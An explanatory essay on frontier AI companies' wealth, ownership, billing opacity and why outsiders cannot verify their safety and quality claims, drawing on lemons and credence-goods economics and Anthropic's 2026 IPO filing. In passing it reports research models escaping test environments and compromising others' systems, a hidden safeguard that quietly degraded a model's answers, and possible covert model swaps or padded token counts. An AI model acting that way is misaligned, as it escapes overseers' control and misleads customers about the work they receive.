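# Wealth and secrecy of frontier AI companies, and why their safety and quality control are hard to verify

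## Frontier AI companies and what outsiders cannot see

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There is no official list of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of these companies, defines the frontier as general-purpose models that perform at most a year behind the best. A handful of companies meet or nearly meet that definition. Their models write software, answer medical questions and handle customer complaints. Most of what the public knows about how the companies test, run and bill for these models comes from the companies themselves.

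Safety practices are what a company does to keep its models from causing serious harm, including harm to people who are not its customers. Quality control is what it does to ensure that customers consistently get the performance it offered them. A company can be good at one and poor at the other. Disclosure is information a company releases about itself, whether or not anyone can check it. Verification is checking a company's claims against evidence it does not control. A company might run excellent tests and publish nothing, or publish two hundred pages that no outsider can confirm, so the amount it discloses is weak evidence of how good its practices are.

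### The companies and how they sell

Subscribers pay a monthly fee to use a model in an app. Businesses and programmers more often pay for an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model. API prices depend on the number of tokens, which are units of text that are often parts of words. Cloud companies such as Amazon also resell other developers' models to their business customers and keep a fee.

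Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sells in all these ways. Its shares began trading in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported from the prospectus, in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, that Amazon would hold 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both without votes, and that sales through cloud marketplaces made up about 44% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Shortly before the listing, the blogger loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

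OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints the company's whole board and owned 26% of the company as of October 2025, when Microsoft owned roughly 27% and employees and other investors owned the rest. Google, part of the listed company Alphabet, sells its Gemini models through its own apps and through its cloud, where it also resells Claude.

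Meta, a listed company that Mark Zuckerberg controls through special voting shares, used to give its models away. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is a closed model whose design and code Meta keeps private. Meta runs the model in its own assistant and has since opened an API, its first paid access for developers. Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) covered the February 2026 agreement by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, to buy xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok. xAI is now SpaceX's AI division and sells Grok by subscription and through an API.

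The leading Chinese developers include Alibaba, a publicly traded e-commerce and cloud company, and the private firms DeepSeek and Moonshot. They have published the weights of many of their models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with enough hardware can run these models and know which version they are using, but customers of the same companies' paid services don't have that assurance.

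### One request, from prompt to bill

Suppose a small laboratory pays Anthropic by the token to use the model Claude Fable 5.2 and asks it why the lab's toxicology readings drift from batch to batch.

The laboratory's request names a model, but some names identify a version more precisely than others. *Gpt-5.6* (Ben_B and other developers, 2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes records of two responses posted in July 2026, one from "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" and the other from "gpt-5.6-sol". The date in the first name suggests a frozen version. But customers receive only text, so only the company knows which weights its servers loaded, whether it compressed them to save computing power, and when it last changed the software around them. Ben_B reported that the token counts for one OpenAI model began to follow a different formula within about three and a half minutes one evening in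 May, though the model name and the requesting code stayed the same.

The system prompt is a block of standing instructions placed before the user's question. API customers write their own, but in an app the company writes it and subscribers do not normally see it. Neither group can confirm that the model received only the text they know about.

The request may also set an effort level, such as "high", which governs how much the model reasons before it answers. The company knows how much computation that level means in a given month, but the customer sees only the label. When Ben_B asked models only for single chess moves, the reasoning from one model ranged from 11 to 21,064 tokens. That range could be sensible, since an opening move is easy and a crowded middlegame is hard, but it is difficult for an outsider to tell whether it is wasteful.

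Anthropic also runs safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect restricted subjects, on every request. The company's help-centre page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists toxicology among those subjects. The classifiers check attached files and search results as well as the typed question, so a paragraph in somebody else's paper can cause a block. The API returns a refusal, usually with a category such as "bio", but the laboratory does not learn how borderline the decision was. Anthropic states that false alarms are rarest in three categories, including biology, but gives no rates for them.

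A blocked request can go to a weaker model instead, currently Claude Opus 5 for biology. App users get this switch by default, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. API customers must set it up and know where to look to see which model answered. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that if the block comes before the first word of a streamed answer, the stream begins with the weaker model's reply and carries no marker. The usage record attached to the finished response lists each model that ran. When the guide appeared in June 2026, Anthropic did not offer the automatic retry through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft services that resell Claude, so customers there had to build it with helper software. The arrangement is fairly open if the usage record is accurate, but customers have to take that on trust.

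When Anthropic launched Fable 5 that same month, it also used a less open safeguard. *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, by mkotlikov, drew attention to its description in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic would keep the same model but make it less effective by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or lightly retraining it. Anthropic had disclosed the practice, but users would see no sign of it and could not tell whether it had affected a particular answer. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and said it would make the safeguard visible.

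Before answering, the model produces reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for but mostly cannot read. According to one reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. Some interfaces have not even reported how many reasoning tokens were used. In *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a complaint about an older Gemini model, the usage report showed 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175, so the customer had to infer the other 142.

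Customers can check a bill by multiplying the token counts OpenAI reports by its published rates. When Ben_B did this, the result matched the charges to a tenth of a cent. But the counts themselves looked wrong, with 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens reported for one four-character answer. OpenAI staff passed the complaint to a specialist team, and only the company holds the server logs that could settle it.

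The laboratory may also pay for the refusal. In June, Bricken and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not charge for input when a classifier blocked a request before any output. By the autumn, Anthropic was charging for such refusals in biology and two other categories to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A false alarm in these categories therefore costs the customer money, and only Anthropic can count how many occur.

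Subscribers get less information than this. *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026), from SpaceXSI (the AI division's current name), lists the usage included in the free plan as "Limited" and in the next plan up as "Base". Buyers who go through a cloud reseller are billed by a second company. For example, OpenAI notes on its price list that Amazon bills for the OpenAI models it resells, and that prices may differ.

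### One safety claim, from test to reader

A company might claim that a new model gives a novice no serious help in making a biological weapon. Its staff choose the questions, the version of the model and the number of attempts for the tests behind that claim. They also hold all the results, including those from tests they later dropped.

Staff then interpret the results by comparing them with the developer's safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Outsiders can sometimes learn who has authority over these decisions. OpenAI, for example, says that a committee of its Foundation's board governs safety practices across the company. But outsiders cannot tell from this what evidence the committee had before a particular release, or who objected. The model may also already be in use inside the company when the decision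 is made, because developers often use their own models internally before release.

Companies publish their safety claims in system cards, but the timing has been uneven. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested the model. It may well have done so, so outsiders can establish only a failure of disclosure.

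Even when companies publish system cards or report accidents, outsiders may not have enough evidence to judge the risks. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who credited OpenAI with publishing its biological-risk tests for the model o1-preview, but concluded that such multiple-choice questions could not show whether the model met the company's own definition of high risk. The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. According to Brundage and colleagues, public documents usually don't state the exact conditions of a test, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz credits the companies with disclosing this, but adds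 that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

Transformer calls transparency the only viable check on companies where no binding regulation exists, while Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust. The two positions are more compatible than they sound. Disclosure lets an expert spot a badly designed test from its description, without having to trust the results, but it can't help the expert find results that the company left out.

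### Why companies keep information back

Companies say that publishing their methods would give trade secrets to competitors. That worry is reasonable, but some competitors already have contracts that let them see information the public cannot. In its prospectus, Lichtenberg reported, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors, customers, distributors and competitors at once. It warns that its cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that helps their own competing efforts, and acknowledges that the resale arrangements let them see its pricing and commercial terms.

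A narrower fear is that a rival will collect a strong model's outputs and train a cheaper model on them, a practice known as distillation. Written-out reasoning is especially useful for this. Anthropic blocks requests that try to extract its model's reasoning and does not offer a weaker model instead.

Preventing misuse is the reason for secrecy with the most obvious public benefit, because a precise account of a safety filter helps people get round it. Anthropic used a version of this argument to explain the hidden limit on Fable 5. In the statement that Willison reproduced, the company said that visible safeguards take time to make robust because users can probe them, whereas it could aim invisible ones more narrowly and release them sooner. It then called this the wrong trade-off. Companies also cite privacy, because users' conversations are often the best evidence of how a model behaves,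 and security, because details of defences help people trying to steal model weights.

Most of these arguments against public disclosure are much weaker against disclosure to an outside auditor who is bound by contract to keep what they see confidential. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers, hired hackers who test their defences, and product-testing laboratories. Trade secrets are no reason to turn away an auditor who has no competing product and faces penalties for leaking. Distillation requires outputs in bulk, whereas an auditor can read a sample of reasoning on the company's premises without taking any away. A vetted auditor who learns where a filter is weak does not pose the danger that a public description would, though for biological details there is a case for keeping even the vetted group small.

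Privacy and security are stronger reasons for secrecy. Users did not agree to let an auditor read their conversations, and each additional person or machine with access to a model's weights creates another way to steal them. Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too sensitive to share directly, and suggest having AI systems summarise or analyse it for the auditor. Privacy and security can therefore justify conditions on access, and in some cases withholding the raw material, but not withholding all evidence about it. For instance, a company could give an auditor the error rates of a safety filter without naming any users.

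### What each kind of evidence can show

Without such audits, outsiders have only partial evidence. Economic theory can predict how sellers tend to behave when buyers cannot judge what they are buying, but it cannot show that a particular company cheats. Audited accounts are good evidence of what a company earns, spends and owes, but contain little about whether its tests are sound. Ratings based on companies' published documents measure disclosure, so a careless company that publishes a lot can score higher than a careful one that publishes little.

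High-access reviews, in which a developer gives outsiders access to non-public models, data or staff, come closest to verification, but the developer can influence their scope, their timing and what the reviewers publish. Brundage and colleagues judge that it is not yet feasible for an audit to rule out serious deception by the company.

A reported failure proves that something went wrong at least once, but it does not give a failure rate, because outsiders cannot count the failures that went unreported. The company that reports the most failures may be the one that looks hardest for them. Outsiders can run experiments, such as sending a service the same questions repeatedly or comparing its token counts with its answers. These experiments can detect changes or inconsistencies but seldom reveal the cause, and they cannot test models that a company uses only internally. Surveys measure how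 far people trust the companies. Most respondents can see no more of the companies' conduct than other outsiders can, so their answers are not evidence of whether the models are safe.

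## Economic theory of products whose quality buyers cannot check

A laboratory that cannot tell which model answered its question, or how much reasoning it paid for, is in much the same position as a used-car buyer. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the used-car market to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of a product and buyers do not. Owners learn over time whether their car is sound, but buyers can't tell, so sound cars and "lemons" (American slang for bad ones) sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of sound cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars left on sale are lemons.

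Akerlof's numerical version is more extreme. Quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars whose quality is below 1. These average 0.5, so they are worth 0.75 to buyers, who refuse to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the better cars withdraw, the average falls to 0.375, and a car is worth only 0.56 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody sells a car. If buyers could see the quality, and had enough money, all the cars would change hands for an average gain of half a unit each. Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

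The cars would also sell if owners knew as little as buyers, because the harm comes from owners knowing more than buyers. This matters for AI because developers do not always know how good their own safety tests are.

### When sellers choose how careful to be

An AI company decides how much care to take, unlike the owners in Akerlof's model, who cannot change the quality of their cars. Suppose a carefully made service is worth $100 to buyers and costs $75 to provide, while a careless one is worth $60 and costs $50. The careful service creates $25 of value above its cost and the careless one only $10, so buyers and sellers have more to share when sellers take care.

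Buyers who cannot tell the services apart, and expect half the sellers to be careful, will pay $80. A careless seller then earns $30 per sale and a careful one $5. The careful seller could earn $25 more by dropping care, and no buyer would notice. That gain is the same whatever buyers believe. If every other seller were careful and the price were $100, a careless seller would earn $50 and the careful ones $25. As sellers drop care, buyers learn to expect carelessness and the price falls to $60. Careless sellers then earn $10 per sale, and a careful one would lose $15.

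A trusted audit can reverse this. A seller that can prove its care charges $100 and pays $75 plus the cost of the audit, so it earns more than the $10 from careless service if the audit costs less than $15 per unit. The limit would be the same if competition pushed prices down to cost, but the gain would go to buyers, who would get $25 minus the cost of the audit from careful service and $10 from careless service.

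An audit's cost per unit depends heavily on how many units a company sells. A $3 million audit costs $15 per unit for a company that sells 200,000 units and 30 cents for one that sells 10 million. The largest companies therefore have the least reason to call an audit too expensive. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licensing among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, but he warns that they can also concentrate power. An audit could have this effect if a large company can easily afford it but the expense would ruin a new one.

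The market for frontier models has grown quickly, so it does not fit Akerlof's extreme case, in which all trade stops. One likely reason is that customers can check some of what they buy.

### Goods that buyers cannot judge even after use

A shopper can inspect clothes before paying and can judge a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added a third category, credence goods, which buyers cannot fully judge even after use. Its typical example was a repair. Some AI services are credence goods and others are not. A programmer can run the code that a model writes and see whether it works, but a manager who asks for a summary of a 900-page contract may never learn that the summary left out a clause.

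*The Economics of Credence Goods*, an experimental paper co-written by the economists Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer, traces two lines of research back to Darby and Karni. In one, buyers cannot observe the quality they received, and in the other they do not know what quality they need. AI customers often have both problems, since they cannot tell how much reasoning a question requires or how much reasoning the model did.

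*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three ways an expert can exploit such a customer. Undertreatment is doing too little to fix the problem, overtreatment is doing more than the problem requires, and overcharging is billing for work the expert did not do. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes close equivalents in AI services, though it does not show that any company engages in them. A provider could quietly run a cheaper model, pad the hidden reasoning with repeated or irrelevant steps, or report tokens the model never produced.

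A provider can combine these practices. Suppose a request takes 800 tokens and a fair charge for the advertised model, excluding profit, is 1 cent per token, so the customer should pay $8. A provider that reports 1,000 tokens and uses a model costing 0.6 cents per token collects $10 for $4.80 of computing. Of the extra $5.20, $2 comes from the false count and $3.20 from the cheaper model.

How a seller is most tempted to cheat depends on what the customer can check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer imagine a garage that gets paid only if the car runs afterwards. If the customer cannot see the work, the garage will do a small repair and charge for a large one. If the customer asks for the old parts back, the garage can no longer charge for parts it didn't replace, so it has a reason to replace parts that were fine. By the same logic, an auditor who confirmed only that token counts were accurate would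 stop false counts but leave the incentive to generate more tokens than needed.

A company's incentives also depend on how it charges and how much spare capacity it has. A company that charges by the token earns more when its model reasons for longer, while one that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same however little its model reasons, so it is tempted to undertreat. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer's summary, Darby and Karni associated overtreatment with experts who had time to fill, and charging for work not done with experts who had more customers than they could serve. An AI company short of chips is in the second position, and padding would use computing power it could sell to another customer.

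In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets lead experts to price honestly if customers are alike, if it is much cheaper for the same expert to diagnose and treat the problem, and if customers can either verify the treatment or hold the expert liable for doing too little. AI services often combine diagnosis and treatment, because the same model judges how hard a question is and then answers it. The other conditions fit badly. A novelist and a bank have different needs, neither can verify how much work the model did, and a bill based on tokens is the same whether or not the answer was good.

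Evidence from other markets suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Overtreatment may not explain the whole gap, because doctors and their families may be healthier or warier of surgery. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a US Department of Transportation estimate, based on a survey, that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

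### Why good sellers might disclose, and why they might not

Careful sellers can avoid getting the same price as careless ones by showing buyers their evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that this incentive can force every seller to reveal its quality, even a monopolist that will never sell to the same customer again.

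Grossman's example is a sealed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who promises at least six must have exactly six, because one with seven would have promised at least seven. Each seller gains by separating itself from worse sellers who keep quiet, until only the worst has no reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling. In the $100 service example, careful sellers would all prove their care, buyers would pay silent sellers $60, and sellers would take care again without an auditor or a law.

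Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product and chooses which to report. Buyers assume the worst about anything he withholds, so he reports every fact that matters.

This reasoning implies that a frontier developer that publishes no safety results has bad ones. But the argument depends on conditions that AI companies often do not meet. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research across many industries, examines why unravelling does not occur.

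Buyers can learn from a seller's silence only if disclosure is cheap enough. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises earlier work by the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia, who showed that the higher the cost of disclosure, the better a company's news must be before it will publish. Suppose that half of all sellers would be careful whatever price they received, but that proving it costs them $25 per unit. A careful seller that discloses keeps $75 of its $100 price, which is less than the $80 that buyers pay a silent one. Careful and careless sellers then both stay silent, so buyers cannot tell them apart.

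For frontier developers, much of that cost is the help disclosure gives rivals. Rivals gain part of what the company loses, so a company may keep quiet even when publication would do more good than harm overall. The argument is much weaker for some facts than for others. For example, the rate at which a safety filter blocks harmless questions is a single number that would be of little use to a competitor, so customers have more reason to be suspicious when a company withholds it.

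Claims also have to be checkable. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer specialist. "Our model gives novices no serious help with biological weapons" is closer to the doctor's claim, since customers have no safe way to test it. Where quality is hard to describe, Grossman suggests that sellers could guarantee a result that both sides can observe, as a lawyer does by charging $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. An AI company could similarly charge only for code that passes the customer's tests. Such a guarantee is much harder to write for a disaster that may never happen, or whose cause nobody can establish.

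Buyers must also be able to tell when a seller is holding something back. Milgrom notes that his result in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders do not know which tests an AI developer ran, so a missing result might mean that the model did badly or that the developer never ran the test.

Even honest and detailed disclosure can mislead readers who have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's facts and finds an equilibrium in which the seller reports the most favourable ones. A developer that publishes a 200-page system card with a positive two-page summary may be doing the same. Grossman adds that broad disclosure laws can worsen the problem by encouraging companies to publish huge amounts of irrelevant material to protect themselves from lawsuits. He thinks such laws are unnecessary when disclosure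 is free, but urges extreme caution in applying that conclusion when disclosure is costly. He also accepts that the laws can help when buyers have no idea what to ask, which is true of most people who use an AI model.

### When wealth gives a company something to lose

Klein and Leffler (1981) offer a more favourable view of rich companies in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They argue that high prices can keep sellers honest because a seller that cheats gives up its future profits.

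Suppose competition has pushed the price of the careful service down to its cost, $75. A company that secretly drops care saves $25 per customer this year. In Klein and Leffler's model, every customer then learns what happened and never comes back. The company loses no profit when they leave, because honest sales at cost earned it nothing. If careful service instead earned a profit of $2.50 a year from each customer, a company that cheated would lose that income for ever. At an interest rate of 10%, the lost income is worth $25 today, so a price of $77.50 is just enough to remove the gain from cheating. The extra $2.50 works like a bond that the company forfeits if it cheats.

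Rivals cannot win customers by undercutting that price, because informed buyers would take a lower price as a sign that the seller planned to cheat. They compete instead by spending on things that would be worthless after a scandal, such as advertising and distinctive shopfronts. Klein and Leffler regard this spending as useful to buyers, who can see from it how much the company stands to lose.

Only wealth that cheating would destroy counts towards the bond. A respected brand and loyal customers count because they would not survive a scandal, whereas cash would, as would chips and data centres if the company can rent them to somebody else. A company could therefore be extremely rich and have a weak bond, or have large debts and a strong one.

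The bond also depends on customers finding out about cheating. Klein and Leffler assume that customers learn the quality after use, which makes the product an experience good. If cheating has only a one-in-ten chance of being discovered each year, the company can expect to save the $25 many times over, and the premium it needs rises from $2.50 to $25. That raises the price to $100, which leaves buyers with no gain. They would do better to buy the careless service at its cost of $50, which leaves them $10 ahead. Reputation can therefore support the quality of code that customers run every day far more easily than the quality of contract summaries that nobody checks. Outside checks that make cheating easier to detect would both catch offenders and make reputation a stronger incentive.

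Rapid growth can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to maintain quality. A growing company's future sales are larger than its present ones, so it has more to lose by cheating. If sales grow by 5% a year, the necessary premium in the example falls from $2.50 to about $1.20. But Klein and Leffler note that a steady flow of new and uninformed customers makes cheating more profitable, and a fast-growing company sells largely to such customers. Growth from existing customers buying more is therefore more reassuring than growth from first-time buyers.

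A company that cares mainly about the near future has less to lose. If it discounts future income at 50% a year, perhaps because it may run out of money or expects the winner of a technological race to take the whole market, the premium rises to $12.50. If the company's final year of business is known, the bond fails completely, because the company has no reason to be honest in that year, and therefore none in the year before, and so on back to the present. The bond can survive if the final year is uncertain.

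Two features of AI further weaken reputation as a check on quality. Klein and Leffler expect reputation to work badly when a cheating firm can expand its output at little extra cost, and a compressed model can serve many more customers on the same chips. They also assume that dissatisfied customers can switch to other sellers. An AI customer may stay with a company that has let it down if only a handful of companies offer frontier models and the customer has built its software around one of them. But a company with many products puts all of them at risk if customers punish the whole brand, so Google might lose more from a scandal over Gemini than a specialist AI company would from a similar one.

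Established companies may also see little commercial reason to accept outside checks. *Market structure, reputation, and the value of quality certification* (2015), a study of sellers on eBay, found that a "top rated" badge helped sellers most when few competitors had one and when their own track record was short. If AI is similar, an unknown developer would gain more customers from an audit than OpenAI or Google would.

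### Harm to customers and harm to others

The quality discussed so far is something customers want for themselves. If a model misreads a contract, the customer who relied on it loses money and may leave. But if a model helps a criminal make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, most of the victims were never customers, so they cannot respond by taking their business elsewhere.

Suppose a company already sells the careful service for $100 at a cost of $75, with an audit that every customer trusts. The audit costs almost nothing per unit. The company is considering a new safeguard that would cost $10 per unit. The safeguard would spare the customer $2 of expected harm and other people $30. Its benefits would exceed its cost by $22, but customers who care only about their own losses would pay just $2 more for it, so the company's profit would fall from $25 to $17 per unit. The company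 therefore has a financial reason to leave the safeguard out, even though the audit has solved the lemons problem by letting customers know exactly what they are getting.

Klein and Leffler's bond does not fill this gap, because the only penalty in their model is losing customers. Customers who got good service have no selfish reason to leave. Some would pay for fewer safeguards, such as a toxicology laboratory whose harmless questions keep triggering a biology filter. Even customers who would be victims of a catastrophe have little reason to pay to prevent it, because one person's choice of supplier hardly changes the risk.

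Quality and safety sometimes overlap. An AI agent that deletes files may destroy its customer's records along with somebody else's. A bank whose chatbot leaks account details has to answer to its account holders and regulators, so it will pay for a model that doesn't leak them. Some customers, employees and investors also care about strangers and will avoid a company they think is reckless. These pressures are strongest for frequent, visible harms that people can trace to a particular company. When the public blames AI companies in general, each company shares the damage from its carelessness and the benefit of its care with the others.

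Legal liability could make up the difference. In the example, the company would choose the safeguard if it expected to pay for more than $8 of the $30 of harm to others. Wealth makes liability more effective, because a rich company can pay damages that would bankrupt a small one. But a company worth $1 trillion that causes $5 trillion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it, and would have to pay only if a court could trace the harm to its model.

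## Financial records: wealth, costs and prices

A company can pay for harm only out of what it owns and earns. Newspapers usually report a frontier developer's market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. This value is based on investors' forecasts. The company cannot spend it, and it could fall sharply after a disaster that led to large damages claims. Revenue, computing capacity and the wealth of founders and staff are separate measures, and a company can lead on one while trailing on another.

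### Value, revenue, computing capacity and personal fortunes

Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in all, and that the first day's trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price by 4 December. That price implies a value of nearly $2.2 trillion.

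OpenAI's value is harder to determine because its shares do not trade publicly. Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic Files IPO Prospectus With Wall Street Regulator*, from June, gave its last valuation as $852 billion, against $965 billion for Anthropic, and noted that OpenAI also planned to list in 2026. By late October the listing had been delayed to 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI's valuation was negotiated with private investors in the first half of the year, while Anthropic's share price changes every trading day, so the gap may be smaller or larger than it looks.

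In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion and Anthropic's was $4.585 billion. OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The OpenAI figures come from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but outsiders cannot make the same comparison for 2026 because OpenAI does not have to publish quarterly accounts.

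Google and Meta are much larger businesses. Alphabet's revenue was just over $400 billion in 2025 and Meta's was about $201 billion, most of it from advertising. AI still strains Google's budget, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported a plan to raise $80 billion for it. Both companies publish audited accounts, but neither reports revenue from its AI models separately. Without separate figures for Gemini, Muse Spark or Grok, nobody outside the companies can calculate market shares by revenue, the usual starting point for measuring concentration.

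Computing capacity is concentrated in a few companies. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases by October. At least $389.9 billion of that, or 82%, was owed to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all compete with Anthropic.

A company's commitment to pay for computing power does not show how much it is using. Anthropic has sometimes wanted more computing power than cloud companies would supply, and its contracts do not guarantee delivery on its preferred schedule, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

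The single share that gives Anthropic's co-founders 50.1% of the vote carries no right to profits, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so personal fortunes come from ordinary shares. A 1% stake in ordinary shares would have been worth $17.5 billion on paper after the first day of trading. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay for about 5,300 employees in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, or roughly $415,000 each. Technology companies commonly pay staff in shares, but this means that people who test a model may lose money if a bad result delays its release.

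### What Anthropic's filing revealed

Before it listed, Anthropic had to give investors a prospectus and file it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. It published the filing, known as an S-1, on 26 October and amended it several times before the sale. According to Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the only income statement figures Anthropic had published before the filing were run rates, which scale a recent period's sales up to a full year.

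Run rates are easily misread. In June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 as $10 billion, more than twice the $4.585 billion later shown in the filing. The larger figure was probably a run rate from late in the year. The $47 billion run rate Anthropic announced in May fits the accounts well, since second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $46.2 billion. Anthropic's statements about sales appear to have been accurate, but they left out costs entirely.

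The filing and its first amendment give the following results for 2026, in billions of dollars. The first quarter's expenses and loss are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | 6.4 | –1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 10.6 | +1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 17.5 | –0.6 |

Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term contracts and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Short-term computing costs significantly more than capacity reserved for years ahead.

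The net loss for the first half was far larger, at $80.7 billion, but Franzen traces about $72.4 billion of it to convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed those investors, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in those six months. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit by the end of September.

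A lack of money is therefore a poor excuse for weak testing. Third-quarter revenue was about $7.7 million an hour, so the hypothetical $3 million audit in the economic examples above would cost Anthropic around 23 minutes of sales. But Anthropic has already committed much of its money. The November amendment lists about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure over the next two decades. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 70% of an earlier $630 billion total was non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay that share whether or not it uses the capacity.

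Customers have promised much less in return. Kahn put contracted future revenue at about $10.8 billion in June, and many customers can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. A company that must pay for computers even if it cannot fill them has a strong reason to keep its customers happy, which should help quality control. It also has a strong reason to release the next model on time, because a safety test that delays the release becomes expensive.

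#### Cost of revenue

Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of revenue, the amount it spent to deliver what it sold, at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion. Serving customers therefore cost about 15 cents for each dollar they paid, a gross margin of 85%.

That figure leaves out most of the cost of developing models. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) uses a broader measure that includes training, and finds that revenue per dollar of computing and infrastructure rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Published breakdowns of these costs are inconsistent. Kahn reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research alone in the first half, while Franzen reports $8.95 billion for all computing. Franzen's total fits the other quarterly figures better, so Kahn's number may include other research costs, such as salaries.

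#### Customers and resellers

The filing also shows how much Anthropic depends on a few buyers and distributors. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of revenue in 2025, about $1.1 billion together, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language article by 龙 based on a confidential draft that Reuters obtained. Customers that large can bargain over prices, and perhaps over access to information, in ways a small toxicology laboratory cannot. The customer base has since broadened; by September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, up from 950 a year earlier, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million.

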